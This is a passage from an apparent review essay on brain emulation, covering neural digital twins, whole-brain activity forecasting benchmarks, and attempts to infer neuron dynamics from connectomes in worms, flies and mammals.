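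One response to these limits is to choose a different animal. Janelia Research Campus is ending its work on rodents and betting on whole-brain imaging of *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult, according to an exclusive listed on The Transmitter's *Brain imaging* page. This would let neuroscientists image the whole brain of an adult vertebrate, but wouldn't help them record the brain of a mouse or a person.

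Most large-scale neural recordings require the animal's head to be held still, so they miss much of its natural behaviour. Neuromodulators are even harder to track than neurons, and coverage of them remains sparse. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that wiring maps of large brains are becoming feasible, but that recordings of single cells in the same brains will stay limited for the foreseeable future. Emulating a mammal will therefore require inferring how most of its neurons behave without recordings of them.

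### Digital twins of the mouse visual cortex

Although no one can record a whole mouse brain, one patch of it yields enough data to train a machine-learning model. Such a model is called a digital twin. Researchers show a mouse hours of video while they record its neurons, its running speed, the size of its pupils and where its eyes point. They then train a network f to predict the activity of each neuron n at time t:

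predicted activity of n at t = f_n(video up to t, behaviour up to t)

Behaviour has to be an input to the model because the same picture produces a stronger or weaker neural response depending on whether the mouse is running and how alert it is.

Researchers score the model on videos they left out of training, usually by the correlation between predicted and actual responses. A neuron responds differently each time it receives the same stimulus, and this noise prevents even a perfect model from reaching a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore show each test video several times, average the responses, and divide the model's correlation by the highest value that the remaining noise would allow. A normalised score of 1 means that the model predicts everything about the average response that the stimulus and behaviour can explain, though not necessarily the neuron's response on any one occasion.

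The MICrONS project, whose wiring map appears in the previous section, also collected recordings of this kind. More than 150 scientists collaborated on it, according to Neuroscience News' *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*. They recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse as it watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same cubic millimetre of tissue. The dataset lets researchers compare what a neuron responds to with what it connects to, but for most of the cells that comparison is still incomplete because their wiring needs more proofreading.

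In April 2025, Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a much more general digital twin in *Nature*. Its network has four parts. One uses the measured eye position to work out what image reached the mouse's retina, and another turns running and pupil size into a signal that scales the responses. A core shared by all the mice extracts visual features from the video, and the last part gives each neuron its own weights on those features. Because the core is shared, the researchers could train it on several mice and then adapt it to a new mouse with far less data. The training set contained 900 minutes of recordings, and the model predicts the responses of tens of thousands of neurons, according to Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function*.

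Earlier models of visual cortex could predict responses only to the type of stimulus in their training data, according to Stanford Medicine (2025). Wang and colleagues trained their model on natural videos, and it also predicted responses well to other stimuli, such as still images, moving dots, drifting stripes and patterned noise. When they applied it to the MICrONS mouse, they could predict each neuron's cell type and location from the weights the model had learned for that neuron, even though they had not given the model this anatomical information.

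This is evidence against the idea that a model trained to match outputs must fail as soon as conditions change. It is less clear how strong the evidence is, because natural videos already contain edges, textures and motion in every direction, so dots and stripes are new arrangements of fairly familiar features. A tougher test would be to silence some of the mouse's neurons, or give the mouse a drug, and see whether the model could predict the neural responses.

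### Forecasting the activity of a whole fish brain

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer et al., 2025) sets a task closer to emulation, predicting the future activity of an entire vertebrate brain. The researchers placed a six-day-old zebrafish in a virtual-reality chamber with its head fixed and its tail free. Electrical signals from the tail controlled the patterns projected around it, so the fish seemed to swim through them. In one condition, a pattern drifted forward and the fish swam to keep up. The researchers then changed how far each stroke virtually carried the fish, and it adjusted its effort.

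The session lasted two hours and included nine kinds of visual stimulus. A microscope scanned the brain every 0.914 seconds, which produced 7,879 time steps for each of 71,721 neurons. A model receives either 4 steps of activity (about four seconds) or 256 steps (about four minutes) and must predict the next 32 steps, or half a minute. For each step h into the future, its score is the mean absolute error:

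MAE(h) = average of |predicted activity − recorded activity| over all neurons and all starting times

Lueckmann and colleagues set aside 20% of the recording for testing in eight of the conditions. They kept the ninth out of training entirely.

Most models beat simple guesses, such as repeating a neuron's recent average, but not always by much. One such guess was each neuron's average response to the stimulus on screen, regardless of its recent activity. With four seconds of context, only 53 of 120 runs beat this guess when predicting half a minute ahead. The best model on short contexts was a video network that worked directly on the three-dimensional images, without first reducing each neuron to a single activity trace.

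With four minutes of context, most of the models performed almost equally well. Time-Mix, one of the simplest, predicts each neuron's activity from that neuron's past, without using the other 71,720. It did about as well as models that could use all of them. Neurons in a brain act on each other, so their neighbours' activity should improve the predictions, and Lueckmann and colleagues think the models probably failed to exploit it. A model can therefore score near the top of this benchmark without representing any of the interactions between neurons that an emulation is supposed to capture.

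Later entries have come from AI systems that write the forecasting program. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes one that searched through many candidate programs and found a model that beat every earlier one, including the video network, except when predicting a single step ahead. For single-step prediction with short context, the best human-made model had an error of 0.0182 after 36 hours of training on 16 high-end chips. In *Aster* (2026), another automated system matched this error with 190 times less computing. It took 34 attempts over two and a half days.

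An average error of 0.0182 is hard to judge because brains are partly random, so even a perfect model would make some errors, and nobody knows how many. Average error is also a crude measure because many neurons are quiet much of the time, and a model can be right about them by predicting very little activity. Lueckmann and colleagues found that errors tended to be higher in the pallium, a region that probably helps the fish learn and remember. *SpikeProphecy* (2026), a benchmark that uses spikes instead of calcium, likewise found that some brain regions are more predictable than others. It covers about 89,800 neurons, but they were recorded in 105 separate sessions averaging roughly 850 neurons each.

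An emulation must also run on its own, using each prediction as input for the next. Small errors can then build up until activity dies out or explodes. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports a model that avoided both failures with only four seconds of context. Its next-step error was below 0.02, but this can't be compared with the ZAPBench scores because the model used different recordings and predicted spike probabilities.

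The next ZAPBench models may be more informative. Lueckmann and colleagues imaged the same fish at synaptic resolution after recording its activity, and once they finish the wiring map, modellers can test whether it improves the forecasts. If a good map barely helped, either the models would be using it badly or wiring would matter less at this timescale than emulation assumes. The timescale is a serious limitation, since each step is about 900 times as long as a spike.

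### Predicting the human brain

Several teams are now applying the same approach to people. In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, which predicts a person's fMRI response to video, sound and language. According to *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), the training data included over 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, and the model can predict responses to new stimuli and tasks, and in new people. It was several times as accurate as the older linear models.

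A larger effort began on 2 November 2026, when Stanford University announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project. The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person, compared with less than an hour and a half for TRIBE v2. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

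The project combines two scanners because neither can both locate and time brain activity precisely. A 7-tesla fMRI machine, which has a much stronger magnet than an ordinary hospital scanner, locates activity to about a millimetre, and a wearable MEG helmet times it to about a millisecond. Participants will do each task once in each machine. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of data collection, each covering a different set of mental abilities. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The team will test its models on conditions left out of training and on other groups' data, compare them with simpler models, and share its data and code. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reports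 that on 11 November the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

The project's boldest idea is "super-resolution". The institute proposes that a model that has to match precise locations, precise timing and detailed behaviour all at once may describe brain activity more finely than either scanner can, and perhaps as finely as implanted electrodes. This could work if brain activity follows patterns so regular that a coarse measurement nearly determines the fine detail. But a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of neurons, which could fire in many different combinations while using the same amount of oxygen. MEG measures timing more precisely but combines signals from even larger groups of cells. The extra detail would fit the scans but remain a guess until someone tested the model's predictions against recordings from electrodes in people having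 brain surgery.

The Transmitter reported doubts about whether the Stanford project is feasible or scientifically useful. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and others are betting tens of millions of dollars that brain models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Researchers disagree more broadly about how useful such models are, even if they predict well. In an exchange published that month, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether the models can explain the brain, and whether an explanation also requires a model of the body.

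Ellie Pavlick and Thomas Serre of Brown University argue that accurate prediction is not in itself a scientific explanation. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," Pavlick said in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises a similar worry, that these models have too many parameters to yield simple laws and may remain "incredible prediction machines". It adds that most results so far cover one brain region or a narrow set of tasks.

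These models leave out most of what makes a brain do anything. For someone who only wants capable AI, that matters more than their lack of explanation, which is not a serious objection. Sandberg and Bostrom never expected an emulation to explain the mind either.

### What a predictive model leaves out

The mouse model has no synapses between the neurons it predicts. Each neuron is a separate output calculated from the video and the mouse's behaviour, so deleting one wouldn't change the others. In a real cortex, the cells that neuron connects to would receive less input and change their activity. The model also covers only about 0.1% of the mouse's brain. The rest of the brain influences the model's predictions through the recorded running and eye movements, which the model needs as inputs and can't produce.

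Models of fMRI data cover the whole brain but don't represent individual cells. The blood-flow signal averages activity over thousands of neurons and several seconds, so a model could match it perfectly even if its internal workings were quite unlike a brain's. Neither kind of model qualifies as even a minimal emulation by the 2025 criteria.

More recordings of the same type would not necessarily fix this. If two neurons always fire together, a recording can't show whether one drives the other or a third drives both. Researchers can find out with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a flash switches them on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues consider such experiments necessary, and researchers have now proposed running them systematically across the worm's entire nervous system.

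Still, prediction is enough for many purposes. Tolias argues that scientists can run far more experiments on an accurate digital twin than on a mouse, and then try only the most promising ones in a real brain. The model doesn't have to work like a brain for this, because scientists will find its mistakes when they test the animal. Daniel Yamins, one of the Stanford researchers, wants to know where to disturb a diseased brain to move it to a healthy state. A model that ranked the options better than doctors can now would be valuable even if its inner workings were wrong. Machine-learning weather models are an encouraging precedent, since they have become very accurate by learning from past weather without simulating the physics step by step.

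If a model predicted everything a person would say and do in every situation, an employer would have no reason to care whether its internal states matched the person's. Sandberg and Bostrom would call it a simulation, but it would still be a capable AI. Such a model would be hard to learn from brain recordings. Current digital twins predict neural activity but mostly don't predict actions, and they learn from minutes or hours of data collected while an animal or person does a few set tasks. The Stanford project's 140 hours per person is less than a month of full-time work. Recordings might instead supplement the training of ordinary AI systems, a much more modest use that doesn't require a complete model of anyone's brain.

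## Inferring how neurons behave from the wiring map

Anyone emulating a mammal's brain would have to infer from anatomy how most of its neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem.

### What the map leaves out

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two cells but not how strongly they act. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers of cat visual cortex* describes a study in which researchers recorded from connected pairs of neurons in rat cortex. The size of the receiving cell's response varied 20-fold, and the number of synapses and their position on the cell explained little of this variation. The researchers concluded from simulations that the main cause was how reliably the synapses released transmitter when a spike arrived.

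Images contain some clues to the strength of a synapse. According to *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026), a synapse's size and the types of cell it joins predict a substantial part of the variation in strength within some classes of synapse. Receptors, which electron microscopy doesn't show, may be a better guide. In the simulations in *The Influence of Synaptic Size on AMPA Receptor Activation*, the number of AMPA receptors (the main fast excitatory kind) at a synapse correlated at 0.98 with the largest number that opened when the synapse released one packet of transmitter.

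The sign of a connection, meaning whether it excites or inhibits, depends on which transmitter the sending cell releases and which receptors the receiving cell has. Software can often infer the transmitter from electron microscope images, at least in the fly. But some neurons release both exciting and inhibiting chemicals. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the worm neuron AFD, which has the molecular machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY but in practice excites it, because AFD also signals with a neuropeptide.

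Ion channels are proteins that let charged atoms through the cell membrane. The mix of channels in a neuron determines how easily it fires, how quickly the effect of an input wears off, and whether it fires steadily or in bursts. A wiring map doesn't include these channels and often misses electrical junctions between neurons. Neuromodulator levels change from minute to minute, so a scan of dead tissue can't show what they were at other times, although Kording and colleagues point out that a cell's receptors would at least indicate which neuromodulators it can respond to.

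### The integrate-and-fire equation

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is the standard equation for a point neuron that spikes. *Targeting operational regimes of interest in recurrent neural networks* calls it a useful description of cortical neurons both in living animals and in the dish. Neuron i has a voltage V_i, which inputs push up or down and which leaks back towards a resting value:

τ_i dV_i/dt = −(V_i − E_i) + Σ_j s_ij n_ij g_ij a_j(t − d_ij) + I_i(t)

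When V_i reaches a threshold θ_i, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage drops to a reset value, V_reset. The term −(V_i − E_i) is the leak. The sum is the total input from every neuron j that has synapses onto neuron i, and a_j is a brief pulse that follows each spike of neuron j.

| Term | Meaning | Does a connectome supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| n_ij | number of synapses from j to i | yes, apart from tracing errors |
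| s_ij | sign: +1 excites, −1 inhibits | often, if the images reveal the transmitter |
| g_ij | effect of a single synapse | no, though its size is a rough guide |
| d_ij | delay between a spike and its effect | partly: it gives the length of the axon but not the signal's speed |
| τ_i | time constant, or how slowly the voltage leaks away | no |
| E_i | resting voltage | no |
| θ_i, V_reset | firing threshold and reset voltage | no |
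| I_i(t) | all other input, such as signals from the senses, electrical junctions and neuromodulators | no |

Synapse counts are only one entry in this table, but they contain a lot of information, mostly about which neurons aren't connected. A fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, so there are nearly 20 billion possible one-way connections between them. With about 400 synapses per neuron, more than 99% of those connections must be absent, so the modeller doesn't have to estimate their strength.

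A compartment model needs similar values for every piece of every neuron, plus the density of each kind of ion channel.

### One wiring diagram, three behaviours

A circuit of two neurons is enough to show why the missing values matter. Suppose that each neuron excites the other through ten synapses and that both have a time constant of 10 milliseconds. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the threshold and let x and y be the activity of the two cells above their resting level. Each synapse passes on a fraction g of the sending cell's activity:

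10 ms × dx/dt = −x + 10g·y

10 ms × dy/dt = −y + 10g·x

If a brief input makes both cells equally active, then x = y and both equations reduce to

10 ms × dx/dt = −(1 − 10g)·x

The activity therefore changes exponentially, with a time constant of 10 ms / (1 − 10g). When the time constant is positive, the activity falls to about 37% of its starting level in that time.

| Strength per synapse, g | Total feedback, 10g | What happens after the input ends |
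|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | activity fades over 20 ms |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | activity fades over 100 ms |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | activity runs away, growing 2.7-fold every 100 ms |

All three circuits have the same connectome. With weak synapses, the pair's response to an input fades almost at once, and with somewhat stronger ones it lasts five times as long. With synapses slightly stronger still, activity grows until something outside these equations stops it, such as a limit on how fast the cells can fire. Small errors in g matter most near the boundary between fading and growing activity. If the true value of g is 0.09 and the modeller overestimates it by 10%, the model's activity will take a second to fade instead of a tenth of a second.

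A recording would help, but it might not settle the question. Suppose a researcher sees the shared activity of the two cells fade over 100 milliseconds. A time constant of 10 milliseconds with g = 0.09 and a time constant of 20 milliseconds with g = 0.08 both fit this perfectly. The researcher could tell them apart by silencing one neuron. The other neuron's activity would then fade over 10 milliseconds in the first case and 20 milliseconds in the second.

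Real brains seem to use circuits of this general kind. An animal must keep certain neurons active to hold its eyes still after moving them, and neuroscientists have long suspected that positive feedback sustains this activity. *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior from a synaptic wiring diagram* reports loops of strongly connected neurons in the brainstem of a larval zebrafish that could provide the feedback. The researchers put the measured wiring directly into a network model and added only a few constraints from physiology. The model's activity agreed statistically with calcium recordings across the population, which is a looser test than matching each cell. The result is still encouraging because it suggests that a few well-chosen measurements can make up for a lot of missing detail when the circuit's job is known.

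### Similar rhythms from different settings

Realistic models have an ambiguity similar to the toy circuit's. A small cluster of neurons in the lobster's stomach system produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order about every 1.5 seconds. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled it with three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to determine the receiving cell's voltage, and each neuron five or six versions with different mixtures of ion channels. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

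About 20% of these circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then measured 15 features of each rhythm, such as burst lengths and the gaps between bursts, and compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features fell within the range found in the animals. These circuits had little else in common. Every combination of neurons could produce a proper rhythm, and all but one of the synapses could take any of the strengths tested. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical output, all the settings that Prinz and colleagues compared differed at least threefold.

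Conversely, they found that circuits with the same synaptic strengths could produce very different rhythms if their neurons had different ion channels. Even a connectome that included the exact strength of every synapse would therefore not be enough to predict what a circuit does.

Later studies of the same rhythm reached similar conclusions. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range, even among model circuits with closely matched timing. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* found that the rhythm tolerates errors in synaptic strength better than errors in ion channels. This makes it harder to work from a connectome, which contains far more information about synapses than about channels.

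In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulated circuits is the right tool for finding out how real circuits are built. Such a database can show that a combination of settings would work, but not that any real lobster has it. Some of the variation among the simulated circuits does occur in real animals, though. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the channel densities of the same identifiable neuron differed severalfold between animals.

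These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to copy a particular brain, because a model can match the recordings and still have the wrong settings. They are more mixed for someone who only wants a working machine. Many combinations of settings work, so the builder doesn't need to find the animal's own, but nearly 98% of the combinations failed, which means the values have to work together. Two circuits that match under ordinary conditions may also behave differently under unusual ones. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a disturbance such as an injected current can expose differences between circuits that otherwise look the same.

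### Filling in the unknowns by training

If activity alone leaves too many possibilities open, a modeller can try to narrow them using the circuit's function. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the fruit fly's motion-detection pathways. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The circuit repeats across the eye in nearly identical columns, so they assumed that all cells of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage. They also assumed that all synapses from one given type to another are equally strong. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million if they had not known the wiring.

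The connectome supplied the synapse counts, and the signs came from measurements of which transmitter and receptor genes each cell type expresses. Lappalainen and colleagues fed the model video and adjusted the 734 numbers, with the same methods that train ordinary neural networks, until a small additional network could read the motion in the video from the model's activity. That network received only one instant of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. They used no recordings of neural activity to build the model.

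The 50 models trained this way ended up with different settings, and the researchers compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to brightening and others to darkening. Together, the ten models predicted the right preference for all 32 cell types in which experiments had established it. The models also correctly identified two families of cells, T4 and T5, as motion detectors, and predicted that the cells that send them input are not selective for motion. Some predictions were wrong, such as that one type, Tm4, responds to a flash in the opposite way from the real cell.

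Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Models with the full wiring but random values for the unknowns still predicted responses to brightening and darkening well, but predicted responses to the direction of motion badly. Trained models that included only which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring between individual cells, predicted activity poorly.

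Training the models on a task did not determine how every cell type behaves. A subtype called T4c responds to upward motion in real flies. The 50 models fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, downward motion, or neither. The upward group, which matches real flies, performed best on the task, with an average error of 5.297, but the downward group was less than 0.4% worse, at 5.316. A single measurement of T4c's preferred direction is enough to choose between the groups, and the models that match it are also right about two of the cell types that supply T4c's input.

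The method depends on knowing what the circuit does, and fly motion vision is among the best-understood computations in neuroscience. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Ila Fiete calls studies like this promising but says the challenge is to do the same for a whole brain, since nobody knows exactly what most of its circuits do. Kording and colleagues warn that settings found by training on one task may need refitting for another. These problems remove much of the appeal of Sandberg and Bostrom's idea of copying a brain without understanding it.

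Researchers might be able to work out some of the missing functions from the wiring itself. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used connections in the fly's optic lobe to predict that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes. Experimenters can test this prediction, but going through a whole mammalian brain one circuit at a time would be slow.

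### How many neurons someone has to record

Recordings can replace some of the knowledge about a circuit's purpose, and a good wiring map may greatly reduce how many recordings a modeller needs. Lappalainen and colleagues found one reason for this in a simulation. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, hid the networks' settings, and tried to recover each network's activity from its wiring and its task. The median correlation between true and recovered activity was 0.85 when only 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Brains are sparsely connected, so this result favours emulation. Adding even noisy estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density, which is a good reason to measure strength at least approximately.

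Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used a simulated network, the teacher, in place of a brain. A second network, the student, had the same wiring but not the teacher's single-neuron settings, such as how strongly each cell responds to input. They trained the student to match the recorded activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for all the others.

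With the wiring and recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the activity of the rest well above chance, but it failed without the wiring. The number of recordings it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe the whole population's activity. For example, one of the networks used the wiring of the fly's head-direction system, which tracks which way the fly is facing. If the cells in such a system encode only one angle, a few patterns will describe their activity no matter how many cells there are.

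If this carried over to mammals, recording only one or two per cent of a mouse's neurons would be much less of a worry. But the teacher in these tests was a simulation, and the student had its exact wiring. Real neurons don't follow the modeller's equations, and real connectomes contain errors. The dimensionality of an animal's neural activity also probably rises with the variety of things the animal does. Emulating a mouse that watches videos with its head fixed may take few recordings, but an emulation that has to behave properly in every situation would need many more.

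Models fitted to real recordings without such constraints can fail in the way the toy circuit suggests. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested how well networks predicted the effects of using light to disturb a circuit's neurons. Generic networks fitted to ordinary recordings predicted these effects poorly. Adding some biological features, such as spiking and a realistic arrangement of excitatory and inhibitory cells, improved the predictions.

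### The worm's signals and its wiring

The worm *C. elegans* is the best animal for testing whether wiring predicts signalling, because its nervous system is small and well mapped. Randi and colleagues genetically modified worms so that purple light activated their neurons and a calcium indicator showed the response. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded the other neurons in its head. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

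A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so one can't simply compare these responses with synapse counts. Randi and colleagues built a simulation from the connectome, with signs estimated from gene expression and standard assumptions about timing, and stimulated its neurons in the same way. Pairs that it predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than other pairs. But overall, its predictions of response size had an R² below zero, which means they were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

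The simulation could have failed simply because its connection strengths and signs were wrong, so Randi and colleagues fitted these to their own measurements, without adding any connections absent from the wiring diagram. The agreement improved but remained poor, even though the model had been fitted to the data it was meant to reproduce. This is stronger evidence against relying on wiring alone than the original simulation's failure.

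Part of the explanation is that neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. The neuron RID, for instance, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but several neurons with no direct connection to it responded strongly when it was active. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides and some other chemicals normally, and the mutants' signals fitted the wiring somewhat better. In 53 pairs of neurons, normal worms showed a response but mutants didn't, so these pairs probably communicate only through such chemicals. Many of these signals were as fast as those between other pairs.

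This result may not apply directly to larger brains. Some of the disagreement may come from the wiring model's assumptions about timing and how neurons respond. The modified worms also moved at less than a fifth of normal speed when unrestrained. Chemicals drift short distances quickly, so this kind of signalling may suit a one-millimetre worm much better than a mammal. Mammals have neuropeptides and receptors for them throughout the brain, but Randi and colleagues suggest that size may limit how fast and how far the peptides act.

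Wiring predicted neural behavior well in the fly's visual system and badly in the worm. Two differences may help explain this. The fly circuit is highly regular and has a known job, so a few hundred numbers could describe all of its cells. The tests also differed. Lappalainen and colleagues mostly asked which stimulus each cell type prefers, while Randi and colleagues asked how large a response each individual neuron produces in every other neuron. An emulation has to get both right. In the McGovern Institute article, Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, concludes from the worm that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

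### A compiler from images to neurons

In March 2026 Kording and 24 co-authors proposed a general way to obtain the missing values, which they call an ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler. They named it after the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. Ultrastructure means the fine structure of cells, and here it includes the identity and position of their proteins. Several of the co-authors, including Payne and Januszewski, develop the mapping methods that would supply the compiler's data.

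The compiler would be a machine-learning model. It would take images that show wiring, cell shape and labelled molecules, such as those that expansion microscopy can produce. From these it would estimate the values a simulator needs for each synapse and each compartment of a neuron, including how a synapse changes with use and how randomly it releases transmitter. It would give a probability distribution for each value, so a modeller could run the simulation many times with different values from these distributions and see which predictions depend on the uncertain values.

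To train such a model, researchers need images and electrical measurements of the same cells. They would disturb living cells in controlled ways, for example with light, drugs or genetic changes, and measure the resulting voltages and currents with electrodes or voltage imaging. They would then fix the same cells, label their molecules and image them. The model would learn to predict the measurements from the images. It could do this in one step, or first extract features that biologists recognise, such as the number of receptors at a synapse, and feed these into conventional equations.

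Recording is slow, but Kording and colleagues argue that this need not delay the project. The amount of data from electrical recordings doubles only about every seven years, while the cost of imaging has fallen much faster. The compiler needs training data on how synapses and pieces of neurons behave, but not on how every circuit behaves. Once trained, it could be applied to any suitably labelled map, including maps of brains that nobody has recorded.

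The data needed to train such a model don't yet exist. Kording and colleagues think it would need paired measurements from hundreds of classes of synapse and cell, in different states and with several kinds of disturbance for each. The MICrONS dataset pairs wiring with activity on a large scale but lacks molecular labels and controlled disturbances. Other researchers have recorded single neurons with electrodes and then imaged their proteins, but on a much smaller scale.

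Kording and colleagues compare their plan to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which succeeded largely because biologists had already assembled a large standard dataset and agreed on tests. The comparison may be too generous, because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, whereas a preserved piece of brain may not contain everything that determines how its neurons behave. Kording and colleagues acknowledge this in a long list of possible problems. Chemical changes that switch proteins on and off may disappear after death or go undetected by the available labels. A synapse's strength also depends on more than its number of receptors, because the cell may hold some of them in places or forms where they do little.

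### The retina as a first test

The proposal includes tests at three scales, all under conditions left out of the training data. For single synapses, the compiler must predict the size and time course of responses, including when a drug changes them. For single cells, it must predict how fast a neuron fires at different levels of input. For circuits, a simulation that uses the compiled values must predict how a population's activity changes when researchers stimulate or silence some of its neurons. Kording and colleagues want the field to agree on the tests and register them publicly before anyone announces results.

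Kording and colleagues suggest starting with the retina. Researchers can control exactly what light falls on it and record its output spikes, they know its cell types well, and dense molecular imaging of it is within reach. A team could record a piece of retina, then fix and image it, compile the images into a model, and check whether the model's neurons respond to light as the real ones did. They write that "the program fails" if this doesn't work even in the retina.

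Kording and colleagues do not say how accurate the predictions must be, and one of their example targets is just "within X%". A reasonable minimum would be for the compiler to beat a model that, like Lappalainen and colleagues' model, gives every synapse the average strength for its pair of cell types. If it couldn't, the molecular detail would have added nothing to its predictions. The true value should also fall inside the compiler's 90% range about 90% of the time. In the worm, which Kording and colleagues suggest as another test, predictions that use the molecular labels would have to be clearly better than the poor ones Randi and colleagues obtained from wiring.

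A failure could be hard to interpret because the team might have labelled the wrong proteins, imaged them too coarsely or chosen equations that were too simple, and each problem would need a different fix. A success in the retina would not show that structure predicts behaviour in the rest of the brain. The retina is stereotyped, and Kording and colleagues accept that structure may predict behaviour well in such circuits but not in the much more varied mammalian cortex.

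Even if every local estimate is good, nobody knows how the remaining errors will add up across a whole brain. Artificial neural networks usually keep working when engineers store their weights less precisely, which suggests that brains might tolerate some error too. But the toy circuit shows that strong feedback can turn a small error into a large one. Kording and colleagues therefore expect to adjust a compiled model to match some large-scale measurement, such as average activity. This would detect activity that grows out of control or dies out, but it would not determine the individual values.

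Something like the compiler may be the only option for human brains, because ethical limits rule out most of the necessary experiments on living people. Imaging a donated brain raises far fewer objections. But most of the training data would have to come from animals, and Kording and colleagues say it is unclear whether a compiler trained on one species would work on another.

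## Worm and fly models and how well they pass tests

### Why nobody has emulated the worm

Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, and a home computer can easily simulate its 300 neurons, but no one has produced a convincing emulation of the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing measurements. For two decades after the diagram appeared, researchers had no good way to find the signs and strengths of its connections. Researchers first used light to control the worm's neurons in 2005. Electrodes can measure only one or a few cells at a time, in a dissected and immobilised worm, so modellers lack electrical data for much of its nervous system.

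The worm is also harder to model than its size suggests. Most of its neurons probably signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes, so the integrate-and-fire equation doesn't describe them. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes neuropeptide signalling.

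Even genetically similar worms of the same age can differ in 40–50% of their synaptic connections. If these worms still behave in much the same way, an emulation may not need every connection to be right, but nobody knows which ones it does need.

Recordings alone won't fill these gaps soon. Neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could forecast neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report an estimate that extending that to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. No institute has taken on the whole job, and the existing data are scattered across many laboratories in different formats.

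### OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

OpenWorm, an international open-science project that began in 2011, is the best-known attempt. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) wrote in *OpenWorm* that the project aims to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The project connected c302, a model of the neurons, to Sibernetic, a simulation of a soft body moving through fluid. The team had no measurements from the worm for many ion channels, so it inferred values from related channels in other species.

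The simulated worm can crawl, but unlike real worms, it does not find food by smell, seek out a preferred temperature or learn. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons drive the muscles but the body sends no signals back, so the worm can't react to anything it touches.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, simulates a worm's nervous system, body and surroundings in a closed loop. The body has 96 muscles, and the 136 neurons are detailed compartment models with 14 types of ion channel. The researchers checked five of these neurons against electrode recordings and extended the results to the others by functional group. The simulated worm moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. It moved forward less well when they removed the neurons' branches or the connections between cells.

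The wiring diagram showed Zhao and colleagues which neurons connect, but not the strengths or signs of the connections. According to their methods, reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, they optimised both to make the model's activity resemble calcium recordings. The correlations between pairs of neurons had a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is a loose match, and it isn't an independent test because they had fitted the network to reproduce the worm's activity.

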